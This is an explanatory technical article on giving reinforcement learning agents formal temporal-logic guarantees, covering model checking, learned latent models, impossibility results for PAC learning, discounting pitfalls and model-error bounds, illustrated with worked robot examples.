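# Guaranteeing that reinforcement learning agents satisfy formal specifications when their state representation is learned

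## What does it mean for a learned agent to satisfy a formal specification?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In formal verification, an engineer writes down exactly what a system must do, and an algorithm proves or refutes that a mathematical model of the system does it. Anyone who wants to put a learned agent into a warehouse or a car has reason to combine the two. But a proof needs a model of the environment, and nobody has written one for most environments in which people want to use reinforcement learning. A program can learn the model from experience instead, but the proof then applies to the learned model, and its conclusion may not hold in the real environment.

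Probabilistic model checking suits this setting because it computes the probability that a system with random behaviour meets a requirement. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace it to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to establish the correctness of randomised algorithms. It now has mature software (PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset), and one analysis of the Bluetooth protocol built models with more than 10¹⁰ states. Recently, its users have moved from checking finished systems towards computing controllers that meet a specification from the start, notably for robots. This work is close to reinforcement learning, since both fields describe an environment with the same mathematical object.

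### Environments, policies and labels

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states S, one of which is the initial state, a set of actions A, and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell, the robot can choose to move east or southeast. If it chooses east, it moves east with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

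A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a policy with memory can also depend on what happened earlier. Fixing the policy leaves only chance to determine what happens, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a random process that produces infinite sequences of states called trajectories. The chain assigns probabilities to sets of trajectories.

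States are just names or vectors of numbers, so specifications are written in terms of something more meaningful, called labels. These are basic facts, such as "crash" or "goal", that are true in some states and false in others. The labelling function L maps each state to the set of labels true in it. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, describe L as a classifier, which is a useful way to think of it because classifiers can be wrong. For now, we assume that L is correct.

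### Three formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about how labels change along a trajectory. Its formulas combine labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and a few temporal operators. X φ means that φ holds at the next step. ψ U φ, "ψ until φ", means that φ holds at some step i and ψ holds at every step before i. F φ, "eventually φ", abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ, "always φ", abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

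Three formulas are enough for most of what follows.

- G ¬crash: the agent never crashes.
- F goal: the agent reaches the goal at some point.
- ¬crash U goal: the agent reaches the goal, and does not crash before it gets there.

The last of these is a reach-avoid specification, and it is weaker than the conjunction of the other two. G ¬crash ∧ F goal forbids crashes at all times, whereas ¬crash U goal allows them after the agent reaches the goal. It even allows a crash at the moment of arrival, since ¬crash need only hold at the steps before. The formula ¬crash U (goal ∧ ¬crash) rules that out.

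The formulas also differ in what a finite stretch of behaviour can establish. A crash at step 500 proves that a trajectory violates G ¬crash, but no number of steps without a crash proves that it satisfies the formula. For F goal, reaching the goal proves satisfaction, but no finite wait proves violation. Verification researchers call formulas like G ¬crash safety formulas and those like F goal guarantee formulas, using "guarantee" in a narrower sense than elsewhere. A formula in both classes, such as "no crash in the next 100 steps", has a fixed horizon after which we always know whether a trajectory satisfies it. Yang and colleagues proved that an agent in an unknown environment can learn near-optimal behaviour with a finite-sample guarantee only for such formulas.

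LTL can express much more by nesting its operators. For example, F G up means that a pendulum eventually swings up and stays up forever, and G (request → F reply) means that every request eventually gets a reply.

### The satisfaction probability

Every trajectory of an MDP M either satisfies a formula φ or violates it. The satisfaction probability of a policy π, written Pr(M, π ⊨ φ), is the probability that a trajectory π produces in M satisfies φ. Saying that a learned agent "satisfies a specification" usually means that this probability is at least some threshold, such as 0.99, in the real environment.

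A run either satisfies the formula or violates it, and the definition contains no discounting. Reinforcement learning usually maximises a sum of rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay, so a disaster in the far future hardly counts. Under G ¬crash, a crash at step three million is as bad as a crash at step three. A designer who cares only about the near future can put a time limit in the formula. An example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues is reaching a goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8.

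Verification checks whether the satisfaction probability meets the threshold, either for one policy or for every policy. Synthesis searches for a policy that maximizes that probability. Nearly the same algorithm works for both.

### From a formula to a set of states to reach

Because an algorithm cannot inspect infinite trajectories one by one, model checkers translate the formula into an automaton. This is a finite-state machine that reads a trajectory's labels step by step and stores only what it needs from the past to determine whether the trajectory satisfies the formula.

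*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. In LTL this is ¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p), where p stands for a visit to the station. The environment has two states, the road and the station. On the road the car can stay there or drive to the station, from which it returns to the road. No memoryless policy satisfies this specification, because the car's choice on the road has to depend on whether it has already visited the station. If a memoryless policy never chooses the station, the car makes no visit, and if the policy chooses the station with any positive probability, the car will almost surely go back again and again.

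The automaton supplies that memory. It has three states, q₀ for no visit so far, q₁ for one visit and q₂ for more than one. Each time it reads p, it moves from q₀ to q₁ or from q₁ to q₂, and it never leaves q₂. A trajectory is acceptable if the automaton spends infinitely many steps in q₁, which here means that it reaches q₁ and stays there. General LTL formulas may need a more complex condition. The standard choice, a deterministic Rabin automaton, has a list of pairs of state sets and accepts a trajectory if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often.

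The next step is to combine the environment and the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. The environment moves from s to s′ with the same probability as before, and the automaton makes the move determined by the labels. A memoryless policy in the product is a policy with memory in the original environment, because its action on the road can depend on whether the automaton is in q₀ or q₁. Some automata are nondeterministic, meaning that they can have several possible moves and accept a trajectory if at least one sequence of choices satisfies the acceptance condition. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) points out that the best choice may depend on future events, which an agent cannot know. Researchers therefore use deterministic automata, or restricted nondeterministic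 ones that avoid this problem.

An end component is a set of product states, together with some of the actions available in them, such that the agent can stay inside the set for ever and can get from any of its states to any other. It is accepting if staying there and visiting all of it satisfies the automaton's condition. In the petrol example, the only accepting end component is the single pair (road, q₁) with the action of staying on the road. With probability 1, a trajectory ends up in some end component and keeps visiting all of it, so the highest achievable satisfaction probability equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also starts from this reduction to reachability.

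To find the end components, an algorithm needs only the support of the transition function, that is, which transitions have a probability above zero. It uses the values of those probabilities afterwards, to compute how likely the agent is to reach an accepting component.

For the three formulas above there is a shortcut. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that formulas without nested temporal operators need no automaton at all. For ¬crash U goal, let v(s) be the highest probability of success from state s. Then v(s) = 1 if s carries the label "goal", v(s) = 0 if s carries "crash" but not "goal", and in every other state

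v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The answer is the smallest solution of these equations. Value iteration finds it by starting from v = 0 in all undecided states and applying the equation over and over. To evaluate one given policy, replace the maximum by the average over that policy's actions. F goal is the same calculation without the crash states, and the probability of G ¬crash is 1 minus the probability of F crash. The cost grows polynomially with the number of states. For full LTL it can also grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, though practical formulas tend to be short.

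All of this is model checking, in which an algorithm takes an explicit MDP and a formula and returns a probability. It works as readily on learned policies as on hand-written ones. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, trained agents on LTL tasks in three small grid environments, combined each learned policy with the environment's MDP, and used PRISM to compute the exact satisfaction probability. Because only the policy was learned and the MDP was the environment itself, PRISM's result applied directly to the environment.

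### When the model is learned too

A robot that perceives the world through a camera, or through a dozen joint angles and velocities, has too many states to list, and nobody can write down its transition function. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) deal with this by learning a smaller MDP from the agent's experience. Parts of their construction recur throughout this field.

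The encoder is a learned function φ that maps each real state s to a latent state φ(s). (Formulas are also usually written φ, but from here on φ means the encoder.) Delgrange and colleagues use a finite set of latent states, each a short string of bits. The latent model, often called a world model in deep learning, is an MDP over these latent states with its own learned transition function P̄ and its own labels. A latent policy π̄ chooses actions using only latent states. It can run both in the latent model and in the real environment, where the agent observes s, computes φ(s), and takes the action π̄ chooses for that latent state. If the latent model also simplifies the actions, a second learned function turns each latent action into a real one.

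A policy therefore has two satisfaction probabilities, one in the latent model and one in the real environment. A model checker can compute the first because the latent model is finite and explicit. The second is the one that matters, but no algorithm can compute it directly. Delgrange and colleagues aim to carry the model-checking result over to the environment, with an error bound that depends on how well the latent model predicts the states the agent visits.

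People have long applied model checking to models learned from data. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an MDP of professional football, learned from records of match events, which analysts queried with LTL formulas to find when and where a shot is more effective than a pass. If that model is somewhat inaccurate, a team gets slightly worse advice. A safety guarantee requires a more accurate model, so it helps to know how a latent model can be wrong.

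### Wrong probabilities, wrong labels, merged states

The simplest fault is a wrong transition probability. The encoder distinguishes the states it needs to, and their labels are correct, but P̄ gives some transition a probability of 0.02 when the true value is 0.05. More data from that part of the environment would correct the error, but there is often little of it. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) constructs an environment with a region that the agent's current policy almost never enters. Errors there barely affect the average training loss, so the latent model can look accurate and still be badly wrong about the region. In the paper's example, the model predicts a reward of 20 where the true reward is negative, and a policy optimised inside the model goes straight to that region. This error is in the reward, but transition probabilities learned from the same data are unreliable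 for the same reason.

A latent model can predict every transition probability correctly and still label states wrongly. Suppose that one latent state represents a robot jammed against a shelf but lacks the label "crash". The model checker then evaluates the formula as if no crash had occurred there, and a better transition function would not help. In their work on distillation, Delgrange and colleagues exclude this by assuming that a real state and its latent state carry the same labels. They meet this requirement by reserving some bits of each latent state for the labels and copying the true labels into them. This works if the true labels are available for every real state, as they are in a simulator but not for a robot that has to recognise a crash from camera images.

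Merging states can cause a subtler problem. An encoder has to map many real states to one latent state, or the latent model would be no smaller than the environment. This is harmless if the merged states behave alike, but the second example in *Deep SPI* shows what happens if they do not. From a starting state, the agent moves to s₂ with probability 1 − ε and to s₃ with probability ε, where ε is small, and the encoder maps both to the same latent state. As long as the agent takes action a₁ there, s₂ and s₃ give nearly the same results, so merging them seems justified. But action a₂ earns a reward of 2 in s₂ and −2/ε in s₃. An agent that tries a₂ occasionally will mostly see the reward of 2. If it switches to a₂ altogether, its expected reward, ignoring discounting, is (1 − ε) · 2 − ε · (2/ε) = −2ε, which is worse than before the switch.

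If we replace the large negative reward with a crash, the probability of a crash after a₂ is 0 in s₂ and 1 in s₃. The latent model uses a single value for both states, so better probability estimates can't make it correct for both. The best average value depends on how often the agent is in each state, which can change with the policy. Fixing this requires a different encoder that keeps s₂ and s₃ apart.

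### A robot that sometimes crashes

A small example lets us compare guarantees by calculation. A robot works in a building under a fixed policy and crashes with probability 0.001 at each step. After a crash, it restarts from its initial state and continues. Its latent model has a correctly labelled crash state but assigns probability 0 to entering it. Training could easily produce such a model, because a few hundred steps of experience will probably contain no crash.

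The robot has two tasks. In the patrol task it must never crash, which is the formula G ¬crash. In the delivery task it must reach a goal without crashing first, ¬crash U goal, and at each step it reaches the goal with probability 0.01. The latent model has that probability right. From the working state, one step leads to the following outcomes:

| Next state | Patrol, real | Patrol, latent model | Delivery, real | Delivery, latent model |
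|---|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| goal | – | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| still working | 0.999 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.99 |

The latent model's only error is a transition probability that is off by one part in a thousand. This error changes the support, because the real environment has a transition that is impossible in the latent model.

The restart reflects how reinforcement learning agents are commonly trained, in episodes with a restart after each. Repeated restarts also make the process settle into stable long-run frequencies of visits to each state, which Delgrange and colleagues need to define the average error of a latent model. A trajectory is the whole infinite sequence of states, including restarts, so a restart does not undo a violation of the specification. One crash at any time violates G ¬crash, and one crash before the robot first reaches the goal violates ¬crash U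 goal, however well the robot does afterwards.

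## Can an agent learn to satisfy a temporal-logic formula in an unknown environment?

Suppose the agent recognises every state, all labels are correct, and the environment has only three states. The agent still has to estimate the unknown transition probabilities by acting. For most LTL formulas, this rules out the usual learning guarantee even without errors from an encoder or a latent model.

The usual guarantee in reinforcement learning is PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After sampling N of the environment's transitions, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best achievable. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the designer does not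 know them and so could not work out when to stop. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues proved that they exist for an LTL formula exactly when it has a fixed horizon, so there are none for G ¬crash, F goal or ¬crash U goal.

### Two environments that look the same

The core of the proof is a pair of environments with three states each. The agent starts in g and has to reach h, so the formula is F h. A third state, q, is a dead end. In g the agent has two actions:

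| Action in g | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| a₂ | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

An agent that keeps repeating the right action reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, but which action is right depends on the environment. Every policy eventually leaves g, and the action it takes at that moment leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so a policy that achieves 0.9 in environment 1 achieves only 0.1 in environment 2.

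Until the agent leaves g for the first time, it observes exactly the same thing in both environments, namely that nothing happens. Whatever rule it uses to choose a policy from these observations, the choice is bad in at least one of the environments with probability at least one half. The chance of seeing a transition out of g in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, 10,000 tries reveal the difference with a chance of about 1%. Yang and colleagues derive from this that a PAC algorithm would need

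N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05 that is 2.3 million at p = 10⁻⁶ and 2.3 billion at p = 10⁻⁹. Whatever N the designer fixes in advance, some value of p defeats it. Better access to the environment does not help either, since the theorem also covers algorithms that can sample from any state at will instead of having to walk there.

The same pair of environments is also a counterexample for G ¬q. For other formulas, Yang and colleagues use longer versions of the pair with suitable labels. They look for an endlessly repeating sequence of labels that the formula accepts, but that could still turn into a rejected one after any number of repetitions, or the other way round. For G ¬crash, this is the sequence in which no crash ever happens, because a crash can follow any number of crash-free steps. The agent's time in g corresponds to the crash-free steps, and a wrong exit corresponds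 to the crash. They use the formula's automaton to prove that every formula without a fixed deciding horizon has such a sequence.

A time limit removes the difficulty because an event too rare to appear in enough data is also too rare to have much effect over a fixed horizon, even though it happens with certainty over an infinite one. Suppose the agent has to reach h within 100 steps, and p is again one in a million. Even the best policy then succeeds with a probability of only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong action lowers the probability of success by at most about 0.0001. However, a policy that usually succeeds within the time limit can still fail the specification over an infinite horizon. The patrol robot that crashes with probability 0.001 per step gets through 100 steps without a crash about 90% of the time, but its probability of satisfying G ¬crash is 0.

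Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms for learning LTL tasks in this pair of environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum. For each p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. In practice p is unknown, so nobody can tell from the number of samples whether the success rate has risen yet.

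These are worst-case environments, and a real one may contain no transition this rare. The theorem shows that the agent cannot tell from its data alone whether it has found a near-optimal policy, but it leaves open whether learning succeeds there.

### Discounting prefers the quick route

Many researchers replace the formula with a reward and then use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For F goal, the obvious reward is 1 on arrival, which discounting turns into γ^k if the agent arrives after k steps.

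Suppose a robot can take a shortcut, which reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever, or a detour, which always reaches the goal in 20 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the shortcut scores 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and the detour scores 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818. The agent therefore learns to take the shortcut, although it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the detour would satisfy it with probability 1.

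Raising γ above about 0.9945 fixes this case, because the detour then scores higher than the short cut. But at γ = 0.999 the short cut scores higher again if the detour takes 107 steps. Knowing the number of states does not help the designer choose a safe γ, because even a single waiting state can cause a long delay if the agent leaves it for the goal with only a small probability at each step.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no method of translating the task of reaching a goal into discounted rewards can guarantee that the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to reach the goal. This holds even if the translation can use everything about the environment except the transition probabilities, choose any discount factor below 1, and give rewards that depend on the agent's whole history.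 They describe an environment with four states in which every such translation fails for some transition probabilities.

The proof again has a quick action and a waiting state. In the first version, the quick action always succeeds and the waiting state holds the agent forever, so a correct translation must give the quick action a strictly higher return. In the second, the agent has a tiny probability of moving from the waiting state to the goal at each step. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, but so late that the discounted return hardly changes. In the third, the quick action also has a small chance of failure, so it is now less likely than waiting to satisfy the formula, yet it still has the higher return. Alur and colleagues note that a similar argument covers safety formulas.

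There are, however, families of translations from formulas to rewards, with one translation for each setting of the discount factors. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed a widely used one in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent moves in the product of the environment and the formula's automaton. In accepting states it receives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discounts future rewards by γ₁, and in all other states it receives no reward and discounts by γ₂. If both factors are close enough to 1, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. How close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, as Alur and colleagues point out, so the designer has to guess.

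Researchers still train agents this way, with good results. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) combines rewards of this type with simulators that supply gradients, and achieves up to twice the returns of its baselines on difficult continuous-control tasks. Its theorem equates the expected return with the satisfaction probability only in the limit as γ goes to 1. At the γ used in training, a high return is a good reason to test the policy, but it does not measure how often the policy satisfies the formula.

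### Objectives that an agent can learn

One clear advantage of a discounted objective is that an agent can learn it with a PAC guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, explain this with a general condition. An objective assigns a score to every trajectory. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two trajectories that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The agent can then ignore everything after step H and solve a finite-horizon problem, for which PAC algorithms exist.

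If rewards are discounted and scaled to add up to at most 1, everything after step H is worth at most γ^H. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of 459 steps is enough to bring this below ε = 0.01. But an LTL formula gives every trajectory a score of 1 or 0. Two trajectories that agree for a million steps can still score differently under F goal if one reaches the goal on the next step and the other never does. For scores of 1 and 0, the condition holds only when the formula can always be decided within a fixed number of steps, which agrees with the theorem on LTL.

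The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is useful because a designer can check it by looking at the objective, without reasoning about environments or algorithms. It holds whenever a program can compute the score to any desired accuracy from the trajectory. Yang, Littman and Carbin used it to show that three existing objectives are PAC-learnable: the 2019 scheme with two discount factors, reward machines (automata that give discounted rewards depending on past events), and geometric LTL, in which every temporal operator has a random time limit.

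*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) builds discounting into the logic. Small changes in the transition probabilities then cause only small changes in a policy's value, which makes PAC learning possible without further assumptions. However, the guarantee applies to a different requirement from the undiscounted one. If a crash after k steps lowers the score by γ^k and γ is 0.99, a policy that avoids crashing for 459 steps and then always crashes is within 0.01 of a perfect score. That may be acceptable for a robot that works in short shifts, but it doesn't meet a requirement that the robot never crash.

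### What the agent would have to know

To get a PAC guarantee without changing the formula, the designer has to supply some information about the environment. The most common choice is a lower bound, p_min, on all nonzero transition probabilities.

This number tells the agent what it may conclude from *not* having seen something. It misses a possible transition in n successive tries with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. So after

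n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

tries without the transition, the agent can rule it out with confidence 1 − δ. For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this takes 688 tries. The agent can thus learn the support of the transition function, and with it the end components.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) turned this idea into a usable method for reachability. Earlier methods with a PAC guarantee needed longer than the age of the universe for systems with a handful of states, but this one often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. The user can stop it at any time and receive a policy with an error bound, though if it is stopped too early the bound can be as large as 1, which is uninformative.

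The weak point is p_min, because no amount of data proves that a declared value is small enough. Suppose an engineer declares 0.01 for the patrol robot, which in fact crashes with probability 0.001 per step. The robot has about a 50% chance of getting through 688 steps without a crash. If it does, the agent would conclude with 99.9% confidence that a crash is impossible, although the robot is certain to crash eventually. For a communication protocol or a game with dice, an engineer can read p_min off the design. For a robot whose position varies continuously, a single next state usually has probability zero, so p_min does not exist until somebody divides the space into finitely many states.

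The algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead requires a length of time, the ε-recurrence time T. For a fixed policy, T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the trajectory has made two visits to every state of the end component it ends up in. By then its long-run behaviour can be observed. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all memoryless deterministic policies.

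The algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Once the count reaches a threshold, the agent estimates the action's transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. Until then, it assumes that the action leads directly to satisfying the formula. The best policy in this over-optimistic model therefore tends to steer the agent towards underexplored actions. The agent follows that policy for T steps, updates the counts and computes a new policy. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an underexplored action within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum, and the number of samples is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

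One can derive an upper bound on T from p_min, but it is a very poor one. Perez and colleagues give

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|),

where |S| is the number of states. For ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 600 billion steps. The method is useful if an engineer can estimate T directly, for instance from how long a robot takes to settle into a routine.

Other researchers make different assumptions. Perez and colleagues mention an algorithm by Fu and Topcu that requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, and one by Voloshin and co-authors that requires sampling from arbitrary states, which a physical robot can't do. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee use the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target on trajectories that reach it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses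 the same quantity for games in which players take turns.

In the pair of environments above, these parameters are closely related. The smallest probability is p, the expected distance under the right action is 1/p steps, and the 0.1-recurrence time is roughly 2.3/p. Each limits how long the agent might have to wait for the event that matters, and the agent cannot infer that limit from its own observations.

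### Regret

The designer can also settle for a guarantee about the learning process as a whole. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, let the agent learn in episodes from a fixed initial state. If v* is the best achievable satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

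R(K) = Σ (v* − v_k), summed over k = 1, …, K.

If an agent never improves, its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. For reach-avoid specifications, the algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues limits this growth to order √K, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. In each episode, the algorithm uses the data to compute an interval for every transition probability. It then selects the policy that would do best if the true probabilities were the most favourable ones in these intervals, and runs it up to a deadline. Without the deadline, the agent could spend the rest of its time in a region from which it cannot reach the goal. In grid-world experiments, the algorithm needed fewer episodes than the PAC method of Perez and colleagues.

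The user can stop as soon as the bound on the average regret R(K)/K falls below ε. To get this guarantee, Majumdar and colleagues include p_min among the inputs in their problem statement. For general LTL formulas, the agent also uses p_min to learn which transitions exist before it can reduce the task to a reach-avoid problem. Some such input is unavoidable. In one of the two environments above, an agent that has not yet left g loses on average at least 0.5 in satisfaction probability per episode, and how long this lasts depends on p.

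A small average regret also does not guarantee that an agent will eventually stop failing. If a policy fails completely in every episode whose number is a perfect square and is optimal in all others, its total regret after K episodes is about √K. Its average regret therefore approaches zero, even though the failures continue forever. This is why Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, regard regret bounds as much weaker than convergence to an optimal policy.

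### Convergence without a deadline

If the designer doesn't require a bound on the number of samples, learning can converge without outside information. One method replaces discounted reward with the long-run average. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after it has reached the goal, so the average over an infinite trajectory is 1 if it reaches the goal, however late, and 0 if it never does.

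For a formula such as G F b, "b happens infinitely often", this is harder. Alur and colleagues proved that no single scheme of average rewards based only on the labels works in all environments, because b can occur infinitely often but so rarely that it barely affects the average. They left open whether rewards tailored to the environment's states and actions would work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that such rewards exist for every LTL formula, provided that they can depend on a finite memory of the past, and that a learning algorithm based on them converges to the optimal satisfaction probability. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1, so it eventually passes the unknown threshold at which discounting stops doing harm. But the proof doesn't show when the algorithm will find good policies, and the algorithm was published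 without an implementation.

Palasamudram and colleagues don't use rewards. Reachability is PAC-learnable if the agent knows p_min, so they let the agent guess p_min. In stage k, the guess p_k, the permitted error ε_k and the permitted failure probability δ_k all equal 1/2^k. Each stage has the following steps.

1. The agent runs a number of simulations. It mostly takes the actions that looked best in the previous stage, and with a fixed probability μ it takes a random one. A simulation ends at the target, or when the agent appears to be in an end component. To conclude that it is in one, it must have tried every action that keeps it there often enough to rule out an exit with probability p_k or more.
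2. It estimates each transition probability from below, as the observed frequency minus a margin. After 10,000 tries of an action, a margin of 0.016 makes each estimate valid with 99% confidence.
3. It merges every end component into a single state. Otherwise two states that lead only to each other could both keep an upper bound of 1 for ever, each because the other has it.
4. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of reaching the target from each state. Because the estimates are too low, they leave some probability unassigned. The lower bound treats this remainder as certain failure and the upper bound treats it as certain success.
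5. It outputs a policy that takes the actions with the highest upper bounds, and moves on to the next stage with all three parameters halved.

In early stages the guess for p_min, which is 1/2^k at stage k, may be too large, and the output may be worthless. Once the guess is at most the true p_min, every stage has a PAC guarantee, provided it runs enough simulations. This happens at stage 10 if the true p_min is 0.001, and at stage 20 if it is 0.000001.

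This near-optimality guarantee implies that, with probability 1, the agent eventually outputs only optimal policies. There are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once ε_k is smaller than this gap, any policy within ε_k of the optimum must be optimal. From then on, the policy output at stage k fails to be optimal with probability at most 1/2^k. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent outputs only finitely many non-optimal policies, with probability 1. This is stronger than ordinary convergence, which would allow the policies to approach the optimum without reaching it.

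But the agent never learns that it has made its last mistake, because the decisive stage depends on the true p_min and on the gap between the policies, and it knows neither. No change to the algorithm could fix this. Suppose an agent could announce, in every environment and with high confidence, that its policy is near-optimal. In an environment where neither action ever leaves g, all policies are equally good, so the agent must eventually make the announcement, say after N steps. In the pair of environments above, with p far smaller than 1/N, the same agent will almost certainly see the same N uneventful steps and make the same announcement, and in one of the two environments it will be wrong at least about half the time.

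The experiments show the same gap between finding an optimal policy and confirming that it is optimal. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies typically became optimal at stage 2. For the dining philosophers, a classic problem about processes that share resources, the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16. Even then, the upper bound is valid only if the agent has not mistaken a region with a rare exit for an end component, which depends on the guess.

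The theory's worst-case bounds are far worse than these results. For ten states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of one tenth, the proven lower limit on the gap is about 10⁻⁵⁸, which would put the decisive stage near 193. With μ = 0.1, the proof's estimate of how often the agent sees the rarest transition would require more than 10²⁵ simulations in stage 4 alone. Palasamudram and colleagues made practical adjustments to get the algorithm to run at all on real benchmarks. The quick success observed on nine benchmarks is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it.

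The staged algorithm also has to store an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. Quasar, the algorithm Chang and Bansal (2026) present in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, stores only one value and one counter for each state and action. It is a version of Q-learning, the standard method of updating an action's estimated value after each step. Quasar removes the discount factor and fixes the values at 1 in target states and 0 in all other final states. The classical proof that Q-learning converges relies on the discount factor to shrink the error with each update. Chang and Bansal show that undiscounted updates also shrink the error if it is weighted by the expected time until an episode ends, which the agent does not need to know. On a standard set of benchmarks, a version that replays each episode backwards found the optimal value every time, with orders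 of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

Quasar also lacks a reliable stopping rule. The printed algorithm stops when no estimate changes by more than a threshold during an episode, but the convergence theorem does not cover this rule. All estimates start at 0, so if the first episode ends in a final state other than the target, no estimate changes and learning stops immediately.

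The theorem also requires that the environment has no end components apart from its final states, so that the agent cannot postpone the end of an episode forever. Chang and Bansal point out that merging each end component into a single state brings any MDP into this form. But an agent in an unknown environment can do this only if it knows which transitions have probability exactly zero.

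## How much can a small model error change the probability of satisfaction?

Suppose the learned model has the right states and labels, and only its transition probabilities are wrong. Suppose also that we know a bound on this error. For every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance ε of the real one, so the probability of any set of next states differs by at most ε between the model and reality. This is a strong assumption, since the training loss of a latent model limits the error only on average over the states the agent visits. But even under this assumption, a small error can greatly change the probability of satisfaction.

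### Errors accumulate over the horizon

Let the same policy run for H steps in the environment and in the model. A particular sequence of H transitions has a probability in each, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The smaller of the two products is at least the product of the smaller factors. At each step the smaller factors, summed over all next states, come to at least 1 − ε, so over H steps the two distributions over trajectories share at least (1 − ε)^H of their probability. They can disagree about an event only on the remainder. For any event E that is decided within H steps, this gives

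|Pr(E in the environment) − Pr(E in the model)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

In the patrol task, the latent model gives a crash probability of 0 instead of 0.001, so ε = 0.001. For H = 100, it predicts that the run will avoid a crash with probability 1, while the true probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. The difference, about 0.095, equals the first bound, and the second bound is 0.1.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the first bound for states that behave alike up to an error of ε per step, and showed that it cannot be improved. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same overlap argument for discounted rewards. They point out that older proofs in reinforcement learning add an error of ε at every step, so the total misplaced probability eventually exceeds 1, which is impossible. With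 ε = 0.001, the bound Hε reaches 1 at step 1,000, while the sharper bound, 1 − (1 − ε)^H, is about 0.63.

The bound also limits how much satisfaction probability a designer loses by optimising in the model. The model's best policy may do worse in reality than in the model by up to the bound, and the truly best policy may do worse in the model than in reality by up to the same amount. The loss is therefore at most twice the bound.

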